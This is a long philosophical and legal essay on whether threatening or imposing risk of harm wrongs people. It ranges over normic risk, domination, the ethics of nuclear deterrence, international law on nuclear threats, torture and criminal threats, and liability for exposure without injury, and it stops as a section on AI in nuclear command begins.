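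Beth may have violated a right not to be put at risk of harm by others. Smith (2024) considers such a right in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. It would explain why nobody may play Russian roulette on a sleeping person for fun, however great the fun, and why others may use force to prevent it. But it would also seem to forbid ordinary activities such as making toast, which creates a tiny risk of a fire that kills a neighbour, even though the neighbour has no right that we not make toast.

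Smith shows that forbidding only risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000, fails as a remedy in two ways. First, suppose a man puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-shooters, picks a gun at random, spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. The risk is only 1 in 600,000, but we would still want to stop him. Second, suppose a landowner has some poison to get rid of. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a 1 in a million chance. Under the threshold, only dumping it in the pond would violate anyone's rights, even though dumping it in the river has a nearly two in three chance of harming somebody.

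Another philosopher, David McCarthy, returns to the idea of a right against all risks and accepts that making toast infringes it. He argues that we may infringe rights when we have good enough reason, as a man might take someone else's medicine to save his own life. Smith finds it hard to believe that a wish for toast could outweigh a right. McCarthy distinguishes toast from roulette by intention, because the roulette player means to impose a risk. Smith replies with a case in which the man's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he fires one of the 100,000 revolvers at his neighbour. The man only wants toast, but this hardly improves his conduct. Likewise, wanting only to win a concession does not excuse a government that raises the risk of war.

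Smith answers that "risk" has two meanings. One is probability, and the other, which he calls normic risk, depends on how much explaining the harm would take if it happened. If the man with the toaster burned down the house next door, we would ask what had gone wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty and why he didn't put the fire out. If a man shot his neighbour in a game of roulette, there would be nothing to explain, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in that one. Normic risk is therefore low for toast and high for roulette, no matter how many revolvers there are. Smith proposes that our right is against high normic risk.

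This deals with the river too. If it would be no surprise for somebody downstream to fall ill, there must be at least one particular person whose illness would be no surprise. If everyone downstream faces the same risk, the landowner infringes a million rights. It also gives the expected verdict on Beth, since nobody would need a special explanation if a drunk driver hit a pedestrian.

It is less clear where special explanations begin. A tired driver and a toaster with a frayed cord both fall somewhere between the two cases. Smith offers only a tentative reason for thinking the right depends on normic risk, which is that the person who acted isn't fully responsible for harm that comes about through some outside fault.

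This distinction separates many nuclear threats from nuclear accidents. When a leader makes a threat by letting a crisis drift out of control, disaster would be a normal result of what he did, as with the two captives dancing towards the cliff. A launch on a false alarm in a quiet year would need a lot of explanation, because someone would have to load the wrong tape, a second sensor would have to wrongly confirm the attack, and a president would have to believe it. The normic risk of keeping missiles ready may therefore be low in quiet times, even though the expected deaths are enormous.

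That would be a serious gap if the right against normic risk were the only one we had, but Smith notes that it could exist alongside a right against high probabilities. On the figures used earlier, a 0.1 percent annual chance of a war that kills 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people gives each person about a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in it every year. That is hundreds of times the threshold of 1 in 500,000, so accidental risks on this scale would infringe the right against high probabilities even if they didn't infringe the right against normic risk.

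### At someone else's mercy

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) cites a newspaper report that cleaners at Amazon's San Francisco offices complained in March 2020 that contractors had sent them into rooms used by people with the coronavirus without telling them. Amazon had kept its technical and financial staff informed and protected. In another of the paper's examples, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother said nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part.

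Maheshwari and Nyholm think these people had a complaint beyond the size of the risk. In what they call a dominating risk imposition, one party has unchecked power to decide what risks the other will bear, and the other can do little to avoid, resist or contest the decision. The idea comes from republican political theory, which counts people as unfree if their options depend on someone else's goodwill, as a slave's do even under a mild master.

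Maheshwari and Nyholm call domination a moral harm, meaning a harm in how people stand towards one another rather than a reduction in welfare. Their view is therefore compatible with much of what Bowen says. This harm also doesn't enter the calculation, because a lower *p* doesn't make the slave any less subject to his master.

This complaint fits deliberate threats especially well. Maheshwari and Nyholm use the gunman who demands money as an example of domination that lasts only as long as the encounter. While he has the gun, he decides whether his victim lives. The complaint doesn't apply to a heart condition or a lightning strike, because the victim isn't subject to anyone's will. Beth falls somewhere in between. She takes Adam's life into her hands, as the philosopher Rahul Kumar puts it, but she has no lasting power over him and isn't using the danger to control him.

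Accidental risks can involve domination too, if someone powerful decides who will bear them. The Alaskans in October 1969 were in much the same position as the cleaners. Their government put them at risk to threaten other countries, and because they didn't know, they had no chance to object. If the flights didn't make their lives worse in any way, the flights didn't harm them in the ordinary sense. But they could still complain that Nixon had risked their lives without asking them.

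## Whether it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do

The Alaskans under Nixon's bombers risked an accident, but people living near the bombers' targets risked a deliberate attack. Many philosophers and theologians believe that it is wrong even to be ready to order such an attack on a city. Their argument goes like this:

1. Killing the people of a city is wrong.
2. Intending to do something wrong is itself wrong, even if the intention is conditional.
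3. Anyone who sincerely threatens to destroy a city intends to do it if the threat fails.
4. Therefore it is wrong to threaten to destroy a city.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan (1985) calls this the Deontologist's Argument because it treats certain acts and intentions as wrong in themselves, whatever their results. It therefore applies even to a deterrent that keeps the peace for a century.

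Hardly anyone in this debate defends destroying cities. Some defenders of deterrence say it can work without threatening to destroy them. Anthony Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* distinguishes these people, who think some uses of nuclear weapons may be legitimate, from those who defend keeping the weapons even though they think using them would be wrong.

The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey thought some uses of nuclear weapons were legitimate. He proposed aiming only at military targets and relying on the prospect of incidental civilian deaths to deter the enemy. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, objects that these deaths would deter an enemy only if they were out of all proportion to the value of the targets, and a disproportionate attack is also wrong. Ramsey replied that "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". He is then claiming that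 a threat can be permissible even when carrying it out would be wrong, whereas his proposal was meant to rely on an attack that was itself permissible.

The estimated death toll also counts against Ramsey's position. In *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, James Hanink cites official American estimates that an attack on the Soviet Union's nuclear forces, other military targets and economic targets would promptly kill between 55 and 110 million people.

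Defenders of deterrence who agree that the threatened attack would be wrong can argue either that intending a wrong act is not always wrong, or that a deterrent threat need not involve an intention to carry it out.

### Kavka's paradox

Intending a wrong seems obviously wrong. If a man sets out to murder someone and his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult isn't innocent just because the neighbour never insults him again.

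Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argues that the principle nevertheless fails in what he calls special deterrent situations. In these, a defender probably can't prevent a terrible and unjust attack without really intending to retaliate against innocent people, and that intention would very likely prevent the attack. Carrying out the retaliation would be wrong, and would do about as much harm as the attack or less.

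Suppose that if a country has no intention of retaliating, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will attack and kill 100 million people. If it does intend to retaliate, the chance of an attack falls to 1 percent, but an attack would then lead to a second massacre of the same size. The expected deaths are

0.20 × 100 million = 20 million without the intention

0.01 × 200 million = 2 million with it

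Kavka thinks that when this much is at stake, and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, we should do what has the best expected result. To accommodate those who hold that deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong, he adds that the choice must carry at most a small risk that we will do so. It is then right to form the intention to retaliate, although it would be wrong to retaliate.

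Most intentions matter mainly because they lead to the intended act. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the occasion for acting on it never comes. Someone can form it without wanting to kill anyone. He wants to *have* the intention because of its effect on his enemy.

Walzer similarly writes that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan calls this absurd, because a country that gave up its nuclear weapons couldn't use them. In the example, forming the intention saves an expected 18 million lives but raises the chance that the country itself commits a massacre from zero to 1 percent. Whether that is right depends on whether our first duty is to prevent massacres or to avoid committing them.

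Kavka's conclusion leads to two stranger ones. A rational and good person can't simply decide to intend the retaliation, even when intending it would be right, because she knows that she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. To form the intention, she would have to become someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, so it could be her duty to corrupt herself. A government that is already vengeful might have a duty not to reform. Kavka finds these conclusions hard to accept and admits that he sees no satisfactory way to avoid them.

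The philosopher David Gauthier tried to remove the conflict by arguing that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. This commits him to endorsing retaliation after deterrence has failed, when it can no longer protect anyone. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis sides with Kavka. The American diplomat George Kennan, whom Walzer quotes, in effect did the same. Kennan imagined a nuclear attack that had killed or injured millions of Americans and said he still wouldn't want to strike the attacker's cities.

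Kavka's argument justifies fewer threats than it may seem to. He thought that special deterrent situations were rare, because bluffing usually has a good chance of working, though he allowed that the nuclear balance might be one. His argument also requires the threat to prevent something terrible, so it does not justify the Soviet threat of August 1969, which was meant to get China to resume border talks, or most of the other compellent threats since 1945.

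### Does the intention corrupt in any case?

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez defended the argument against deterrence in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). As Hanink explains in his review, they believed that Western democracies had a duty to defend themselves and could not do so effectively without nuclear weapons. But a duty doesn't permit every means of fulfilling it. Our duty to care for the sick, for example, doesn't allow us to take a healthy person's kidneys to save a dying patient.

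Finnis, Boyle and Grisez hold that our intentions shape our character. On their view, someone who intends to kill innocent people under certain conditions already has the character of a murderer, even if those conditions never arise. They compare a nuclear-armed government to a bank robber who takes a hostage and intends to kill her if the guards attack. The robber doesn't want to kill her, expects that he won't have to, and makes the threat only to keep the guards from attacking, but we still don't excuse him.

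The robber example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a conditional and reluctant intention must be harmless, but it is weaker against Kavka, because the guards wouldn't be committing a terrible injustice by attacking the robber. A better test would be a man who could save a city only by taking a hostage and being ready to kill her. Many people would hesitate to condemn him, but Finnis, Boyle and Grisez still would.

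McMahan objects to arguments against nuclear deterrence that rely on the damage it does to the characters of those who run it. He thinks these arguments treat the offenders as the victims, as though deterrence were wrong because it is bad for Ronald Reagan or Margaret Thatcher. In his view, we should worry about the people the weapons would kill. He criticises J. E. Hare and Carey Joynt for weighing the mental health of the crews who bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki without mentioning, in the same passage, the people they killed.

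This objection doesn't refute Finnis, Boyle and Grisez if they mean that corruption is a sign that the intention is wrong, not a harm to add to the total. McMahan himself thinks this reading of their argument is more plausible. But then we first have to know whether the intention is wrong, and the appeal to corruption doesn't settle that. Kavka already accepts that a good person would have to corrupt herself to form the intention, but he disagrees with Finnis, Boyle and Grisez about whether anything could justify doing so.

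They hold that nothing could, partly because they don't think we can measure such choices and their results on a common scale. Hanink adds that arguments from consequences have led to both "Better dead than Red" and its opposite. The estimates of nuclear risk are too uncertain to settle that dispute. But that uncertainty isn't a reason to ignore the real figures if they turn out to be as lopsided as 20 million against 2 million.

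They say officials should oppose bills that maintain the deterrent and soldiers should refuse orders to maintain it, but citizens may pay their taxes and vote for candidates who support it. Hanink is unconvinced that citizens may vote for such candidates. In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from the early 1980s, Grisez said that everyone who shares the intention to kill should repent and help dismantle the deterrent immediately.

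### Bluffing

A robber with a toy gun threatens to kill without intending to, so the argument doesn't apply to him. Nor would it apply to a president who had secretly decided never to fire nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Deterrence by Bluff* (1962), an article in the Catholic journal Blackfriars, warned critics that it was very difficult to prove that Western governments really meant to use their weapons immorally. A bluff is dishonest, but as McMahan says, it would be absurd to condemn a nuclear policy merely for its dishonesty.

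But a president can't bluff alone, because other people have to fire the missiles. If they were all bluffing too, an enemy would soon find out, so governments choose and train officers who will obey the order. The New York Review of Books gives the example of Polaris missile submarine crews, who must really intend to launch if their superiors tell them to, whatever their leaders privately intend. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez call deterrence a "social act" because it depends on the work of tens of thousands of people and the political support of many more. At most a few people at the top could be bluffing.

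A bluffing president therefore avoids the intention himself by making sure that thousands of others have it. If it is wrong for them to have it, he can hardly claim to be innocent. Voters are in a similar position. McMahan points out that a politician can't campaign on a promise to bluff, so citizens who support deterrence authorise their leaders to intend to carry out the threat.

McMahan imagines a leader who alone can release his country's weapons and is certain that he never would. His bluff will almost certainly prevent an attack that would kill millions. The officers under him still intend to obey an order to fire, so the argument from intention condemns the policy even though there is no chance that it will lead to a massacre. McMahan thinks the leader has a duty to bluff.

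Real leaders don't fully control whether their weapons are used. In October 1962, Khrushchev couldn't have prevented a launch from B-59 by privately deciding never to use nuclear weapons. A bluffing president may also die in office and leave the arsenal to a successor who isn't bluffing. So in practice a bluff still carries some risk, even if the person making it has a clear conscience.

Leaving the decision open doesn't help much either. McMahan describes two countries facing the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria fully intend to retaliate, while those of Incertia, having read the moral arguments, have deliberately not made up their minds. Their enemy senses the difference. Suppose that it has a 1 percent chance of attacking Sinceria, which would retaliate nine times out of ten, and a 10 percent chance of attacking Incertia, which would retaliate half the time. The chance that each country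 ends up firing its weapons is

0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9 percent for Sinceria

0.10 × 0.5 = 5 percent for Incertia

The argument condemns Sinceria but not Incertia, although Incertia is more than five times as likely to commit a massacre. McMahan concludes that the argument has the wrong focus, and he would replace it with the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to *risk* doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. This principle explains much of what people dislike about deterrence. But it isn't absolute, so whether deterrence is wrong depends on how large the risk is and what would happen without the deterrent.

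Automatic retaliation wouldn't get around the argument. If a computer launched the missiles as soon as an attack began, nobody would have to decide to kill anyone at that moment. Walzer replies that the people who designed the program and the leaders who ordered it would still have planned the killing and intended it to happen under certain conditions.

### Babies on bumpers

Ramsey's best-known objection to threatening cities is about the people threatened. He asked readers to imagine a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads, because every driver had discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly, because it would attack innocent lives and use them as a mere means of restraining the drivers.

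Nuclear deterrence seems to use people in the same way. The United States threatened ordinary Soviet citizens to influence the men in the Kremlin, over whom those citizens had very little control. Steven Lee, in *Morality, Prudence, and Nuclear Weapons* (1993), analyses deterrence as a form of hostage-holding, which threatens innocent people to control what somebody else does. Unlike the robber's victim, who can save herself by handing over her wallet, a hostage depends for her safety on how other people respond.

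Walzer thinks the comparison misleads us about what nuclear deterrence does to people. Ramsey's babies would probably be traumatised for life. In the Franco-Prussian War, German officers made civilians ride on military trains to deter saboteurs, and those civilians lost their freedom. But the citizens of nuclear states go to work, raise children and mostly forget about the missiles. Walzer concludes that deterrence "cannot be condemned for anything it does to its hostages".

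Walzer overstates a little how lightly the nuclear threat weighs on people. In 1977 he wrote that he knew of no evidence for the psychological damage critics had predicted, and that most people didn't notice the threat. Surveys have since found that many people do fear nuclear war, but the effects seem mostly mild, so Walzer is right that living under deterrence is nothing like being tied to a car bumper.

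Most of us would still object to Ramsey's scheme if the babies slept through every journey and got home unhurt. Their parents could complain that someone had endangered the babies without consent to control how other people drive. That complaint doesn't depend on trauma or confinement, and both it and the complaint of domination also apply to deterrence.

In another way, Ramsey's image makes deterrence look better than it is, because nobody on the road means to kill the babies. Walzer suggests a closer comparison, in which the police try to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. We would find this repugnant even if it worked so well that the police never killed anyone. For Walzer, the immorality of deterrence lies in that readiness to kill, not in any injury it does to the hostages.

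But Walzer doesn't conclude that governments must disarm at once. He considers the nuclear age a permanent "supreme emergency", because a country without nuclear weapons can't defend itself against an enemy willing to use them. He thinks deterrence is a bad way of coping with this emergency, but that there may be no other practical way while states remain sovereign and suspicious of each other. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez agree with Walzer that the intention is immoral, but disagree with him about whether a government may ever act immorally to save its people.

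### Equally wrong, but not equally damaging

Whether threatening a city is as wrong as destroying it depends on how strict the ban on wrongful intentions is. If the benefits of a threat can sometimes outweigh that ban, threatening can be the lesser wrong, and we have to compare consequences. McMahan argues that anyone who considers the ban absolute must accept that a successful policy of deterrence is just as wrong as nuclear war. He reasons that the wrongness of breaking a duty matches how much it would take to override it, and nothing can override an absolute duty.

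Some traditions come close to accepting this. McMahan cites the Catholic writer J. Bryan Hehir, who says that traditional moral theology considers a settled intention to do evil as culpable as the deed. But few critics of deterrence act as if they believed it. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops said that deterrence must not involve an intention to kill the innocent, and then gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The British philosopher Barrie Paskins thought the West should give up its immoral intention gradually, like a man ending an affair with a mistress who might kill herself if he left suddenly. Neither the bishops nor Paskins would have allowed a government that was actually burning cities to stop gradually. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez are more consistent, since they want the threat to end at once.

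Someone who accepts that threatening an act is as wrong as carrying it out can still say that carrying it out is much worse for the victims. McMahan points out that an absolutist has to consider murdering one person as wrong as murdering a hundred, but can still recognise that a hundred deaths are worse than one. Walzer, who condemns the threat as immoral, also says that killing millions is worse than threatening to kill them.

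The robber's intention to shoot affects his guilt far more than it affects his victim's losses. A robber who has a loaded gun and means to fire if his victim refuses may be nearly as bad as a murderer, but a victim who complies still loses far less than her life. A robber with a toy gun can take just as much without intending to kill anyone. The intention to shoot matters to the victim mainly because it puts her at risk of being shot.

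The same is true of governments. A leader who would never fire a missile could bluff another country into giving up a province, while one who intended to fire might get nothing because nobody believed him.

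## How law ranks threats and risks against completed harm

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or political independence. A government that says it is ready to use such force breaks this rule even if its leaders are bluffing, though a leader who bluffs may be less guilty than one who means to fire.

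The UN General Assembly asked the organisation's main court whether the law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In a non-binding advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) began with the principle that if using force in a given case would be illegal for any reason, threatening to use it would be illegal too. Its examples were compellent threats, made to get territory from another state or to make that state follow particular political or economic policies. The Soviet threat to China in August 1969 would presumably have been illegal under this principle. No government disputed the principle before the Court, including those that rely on nuclear deterrence.

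The principle leads to the same conclusion as the Deontologist's Argument without anyone having to establish what a president intends. It also does not allow Kavka's exception. If retaliating against a city would be illegal, so is threatening to do it, however many lives the threat might save. But a state that threatens only lawful self-defence does nothing illegal, even if the threat is terrifying.

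The Charter does rank threats below attacks in how it lets the victim respond. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A state that has only been threatened can go to the Security Council, but it can't use force. (Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but lawyers disagree about whether they have one.) This difference makes sense because, if any threat justified a war, each of Russia's nuclear threats (135 by the broadest count) would have justified one.

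### What the Court left undecided

The legality of a nuclear threat depends on the legality of nuclear use, so the judges had to consider use first. By eleven votes to three, they found no general ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. A state defending itself must still use only necessary and proportionate force and must not use weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets. The Court thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements and concluded that using or threatening to use them would generally be illegal.

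The court then left open a possible exception, saying it could not decide whether a state may use nuclear weapons in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence", when its survival is at stake. The fourteen judges split evenly on this answer, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven judges who opposed it had also voted against the finding that no general ban exists, so they probably thought the answer too lenient.

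Much of the disagreement was about facts. Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the open sea might kill few civilians, and the United States said that modern weapons could hit military targets precisely. A committee of the New York County Lawyers Association later called the American claim unpersuasive, partly because the US military acknowledges in its own manual that nobody can guarantee keeping a nuclear war under control. The Court complained that no state defending limited nuclear use had described the precise circumstances that would justify it, or shown that it wouldn't escalate.

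Several governments argued that the danger of escalation is so great that no nuclear strike could be proportionate. The judges avoided this argument from expected harm. They saw no need to quantify the risks and only told states to bear them in mind. They also refused to rule on the policy of deterrence. They said that owning nuclear weapons may suggest a readiness to use them, but that whether this readiness is an illegal threat depends on what use the owner has in mind. So the opinion is least definite about the threat that nuclear states rely on most, to use the weapons if their survival is in danger.

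### The 2017 ban and who is bound by it

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has no such exception. Its parties promise never to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls it the first binding international agreement to prohibit the weapons comprehensively. The treaty was adopted in July 2017 and took effect in January 2021.

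A treaty binds only the states that join it. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that 75 had joined by December 2026, when the parties held their first review conference. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The ban on threats therefore applies only to governments that have no nuclear weapons, though the treaty also stops them from hosting another country's.

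Nuclear powers have made narrower promises. The International Court of Justice noted that five of them ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members of Latin America's nuclear-free zone. Britain and the United States reserved the right to reconsider the promise if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-armed state.

Since 2025 the parties to the 2017 treaty have increasingly described deterrence as a danger to themselves. At their March 2025 meeting they declared that nuclear weapons threaten "the existence of all states", including those that firmly oppose deterrence, according to UNA-UK's *TPNW states reject nuclear deterrence as a legitimate security strategy*. Austria's Alexander Kmentt had coordinated a report on their security concerns, which VCDNP's *Security Risks Emanating from Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes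 as an attempt to connect humanitarian and security arguments. *NPT News in Review*, a newsletter from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, quotes the report's conclusion that deterrence rests on "extreme risks and an ethos of fear". The 2026 conference called it "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately.

Most of these governments are bystanders, such as Austria. Nobody is demanding anything of it, but soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could ruin its harvests, and it has no say in whether that happens. Its complaint resembles that of the Alaskans whom Nixon's bombers flew over. The declarations don't settle whether deterrence also protects Austria by preventing large wars, and they don't entitle anyone to compensation for living with the risk.

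### Threats of torture

The law comes closest to equating threats with acts when the threatened act is torture. The UN Convention against Torture covers severe suffering "whether physical or mental". Nils Melzer, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, insisted in his report to the Human Rights Council, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), that all methods of torture fall under one prohibition and that psychological methods are no less serious than physical ones. That legal rule is clear enough, but his further claim that the two cause equally severe suffering is harder to establish because studies such as the one of Yugoslav survivors are limited.

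The European Court of Human Rights considered a threat of torture in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). Magnus Gäfgen had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, killed him, and then collected a ransom. The police arrested Gäfgen and, hoping the boy was still alive, threatened him with severe pain unless he said where the boy was. He told them within about ten minutes.

The court held that the police had violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, which has no exceptions, even to save a child. It accepted that a threat of torture can be torture, depending on how severe the pressure is and how much the victim suffers. But it classified this threat as inhuman treatment, which ranks below torture. The interrogation had been short, and Gäfgen had no medical evidence of lasting psychological damage. An earlier panel of the same court had said that the threatened treatment would have been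 torture if the police had carried it out.

The threat was absolutely forbidden, but German judges had treated it much more leniently than the European court did. They convicted two officers but sent neither to prison, imposing only suspended fines of 3,600 and 10,800 euros. The European court called these fines almost token and manifestly disproportionate. A Frankfurt court later awarded Gäfgen 3,000 euros in compensation.

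The American federal torture statute applies to officials who intend to cause severe physical or mental pain to someone in their custody, and its maximum sentence is twenty years if the victim survives. Unlike physical pain, mental pain qualifies only if it involves "prolonged mental harm" from one of a few listed causes, which include threats of severe pain and of imminent death. A 2002 Justice Department memo suggested that mental harm had to last months or even years, but the department withdrew the memo two years later.

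Under this definition, a guard who stages a sham execution may escape conviction if his prisoner recovers quickly. Melzer notes in his report for the UN Human Rights Council that UN bodies have rejected definitions that restrict mental torture to suffering from such causes. They object because isolation or humiliation can be just as cruel without any threat of death or physical pain, not because the definitions count threats.

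### Threats as crimes

American courts usually give three reasons for punishing threats even though the Constitution protects speech. Threats frighten people, the fear disrupts their lives, and the violence may happen. The Supreme Court listed these reasons in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). They correspond to three of the four harms of a threat: fear, precautions and the chance that the threat is carried out. Laws against robbery and blackmail deal with the fourth, the concession the victim makes.

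*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) shows the first two harms in an ordinary stalking case. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

The Supreme Court set aside Counterman's conviction by seven votes to two, because the prosecution hadn't had to prove anything about what he understood. It held that to be convicted, a speaker must at least be reckless, meaning that he knows others could take his words as threatening violence and says them anyway. He doesn't have to intend violence. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion accepted that what a message conveys to its recipient can make it a threat, whatever the sender was thinking. The justices added the requirement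 to protect other speakers, who might keep quiet for fear that a jury would misread a joke or an angry political remark. Some people who cause real fear therefore go unpunished, even though the court didn't consider that fear harmless.

The table compares the maximum sentences for threats and acts in English criminal law, using the basic offences.

| Threat | Maximum | Act | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
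| Making someone expect immediate force | 6 months | Using minor force | 6 months |
| Threatening to damage property | 10 years | Damaging it | 10 years |
| Threatening to burn property | 10 years | Arson | Life |
| Threatening to kill | 10 years | Murder | Life, which is mandatory |

For minor violence, the law treats the threat and the act the same, which is reasonable because waiting for a slap can be about as bad as the slap. The penalties diverge as the threatened harm grows, because the harm of being threatened doesn't grow as quickly. A death threat is more frightening than the threat of a slap, but not by as much as death is worse than a slap.

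The offence of threatening to kill requires an intention to make the victim afraid, but no intention to kill. The robber with the toy gun could be guilty of it. He is also guilty of robbery, which covers taking property by force or by making someone fear force. The maximum sentence for robbery is life imprisonment, whether the robber uses force or only threatens it. The maximum is seven years for theft without threats or force, and fourteen for blackmail. Adding a threat to a theft therefore makes it a much more serious crime, even if the victim loses the same property.

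### Exposure without injury

Criminal law also punishes people who endanger others without threatening them. If Beth drives drunk in England and narrowly misses Adam, she can go to prison for up to six months. If the same careless, drunk driving kills him, she can go to prison for life.

Courts are more reluctant to award compensation for a danger that never caused harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered an error by a credit-reporting company. TransUnion compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals, and marked those whose names matched. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car, the dealer saw the warning and refused to sell to him.

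Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of warning in their files. TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 people during the seven months covered by the case. The other 6,332 had the warning only in TransUnion's internal files. A jury awarded each person about $7,300, or $60 million in total.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 6,332 could not claim damages in a federal court. A person must have suffered a concrete harm to sue there, and a risk of future harm doesn't count unless exposure to the risk causes a separate injury, such as emotional distress. The majority noted that there was no evidence these people even knew about the warnings. It compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, and who would normally have no reason to sue.

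This is close to Rowe's answer about Adam and Beth, though the court was deciding who may bring a case, not what harm is. The court also distinguished compensation from prevention. Someone who faces a sufficiently serious and imminent risk may ask a federal judge to order the other party to stop, even before any injury. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the dissenters, thought a violation of the plaintiffs' own legal rights should be enough to let them sue. The dissenters also doubted that the risk was speculative, because TransUnion's business was selling reports and it had sold those of more than a fifth of the group in seven months.

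The EU's Court of Justice seems to have taken the opposite view in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had found that a component in some of its pacemakers could gradually fail, which might drain the battery without warning. It advised doctors to consider replacing the devices. Two German patients had surgery to replace theirs, and their health insurers asked the manufacturer's successor to pay for the operations. Nobody had shown that either patient's pacemaker was faulty.

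The court held that if pacemakers of the same group or production series have a potential defect, judges may treat each one as defective without proof that it is faulty. Patients depend on pacemakers to stay alive, so they are entitled to expect an especially high level of safety. The manufacturer is liable for the cost of replacement surgery if the surgery is necessary to remove the danger. A third patient had a defibrillator with a magnetic switch that could stick, and the court left it to German judges to decide whether turning off the switch would have been enough.

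The two rulings differ less than they seem to, because neither court awarded money for a bare probability of harm. *Boston Scientific* made the manufacturer pay for an operation, which was a sensible precaution and also a physical injury. The ruling gave nothing to a patient who kept a suspect pacemaker and died years later of something else. The American court left room for claims by people whom the exposure had injured in some other way. The practical difference is that European patients don't have to prove that the danger was present in their own device, which would be difficult without removing it.

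EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It extends liability without fault to software, including AI systems, but not to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. According to its explanatory text, courts may treat a life-sustaining device as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of private data, so a user whom faulty software endangers but doesn't harm in any of these ways has no claim under it.

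### Reasons for the difference

The simplest reason to punish a threat less than the act is that a threat usually does less harm. Deterrence is another reason, and it applies even if the two are equally wicked. The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that equal penalties for unequal crimes leave nothing to deter people from the worse one. If a robber faced life imprisonment both for pointing a gun and for firing it, he would face no extra punishment for shooting the only witness.

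Treating two drunk drivers differently is harder to justify when the only difference is that a pedestrian happened to be in front of one of them. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state laws, reduces such differences by grading most attempted crimes as severely as completed ones. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), David Lewis suggested thinking of the system as a lottery, in which a person who risks someone else's life also risks heavy punishment. Suppose each drunken journey has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, and every driver who kills gets ten years. Each journey then carries an expected sentence of about four days. Lewis wasn't sure such a lottery would be just, but it does punish everyone who takes the risk, including those who are lucky, by exposing them to the chance of prison.

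The same arithmetic applies to compensation. Suppose a company exposes 1,000 people to a 1 percent chance of an injury that would cost 100,000 dollars. Paying everyone for the risk would take 1,000 dollars each, or a million dollars in total. Waiting and compensating only the injured in full would also take about a million dollars, and the money would go to the ten or so people who need it. The company has the same reason to be careful either way, but waiting spares courts from guessing probabilities and from counting the same harm twice.

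Compensation after harm works only if the injured can find the person responsible, prove the cause and collect the money. A company with assets of a million dollars has no financial reason to care whether it risks a loss of ten million or ten billion, because it can't pay either. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Governments deal with it by requiring insurance, licensing dangerous activities and setting safety rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. A driver has to insure her car even if she never has an accident, and an inspector can close an unsafe factory before an accident happens. For nuclear arsenals, compensation after the weapons were used would be useless and no court can order the owners to disarm, so prevention depends on what the owners agree to.

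## AI as a means of threatening

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not machines, should decide whether to fire nuclear weapons, as the retired American general Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

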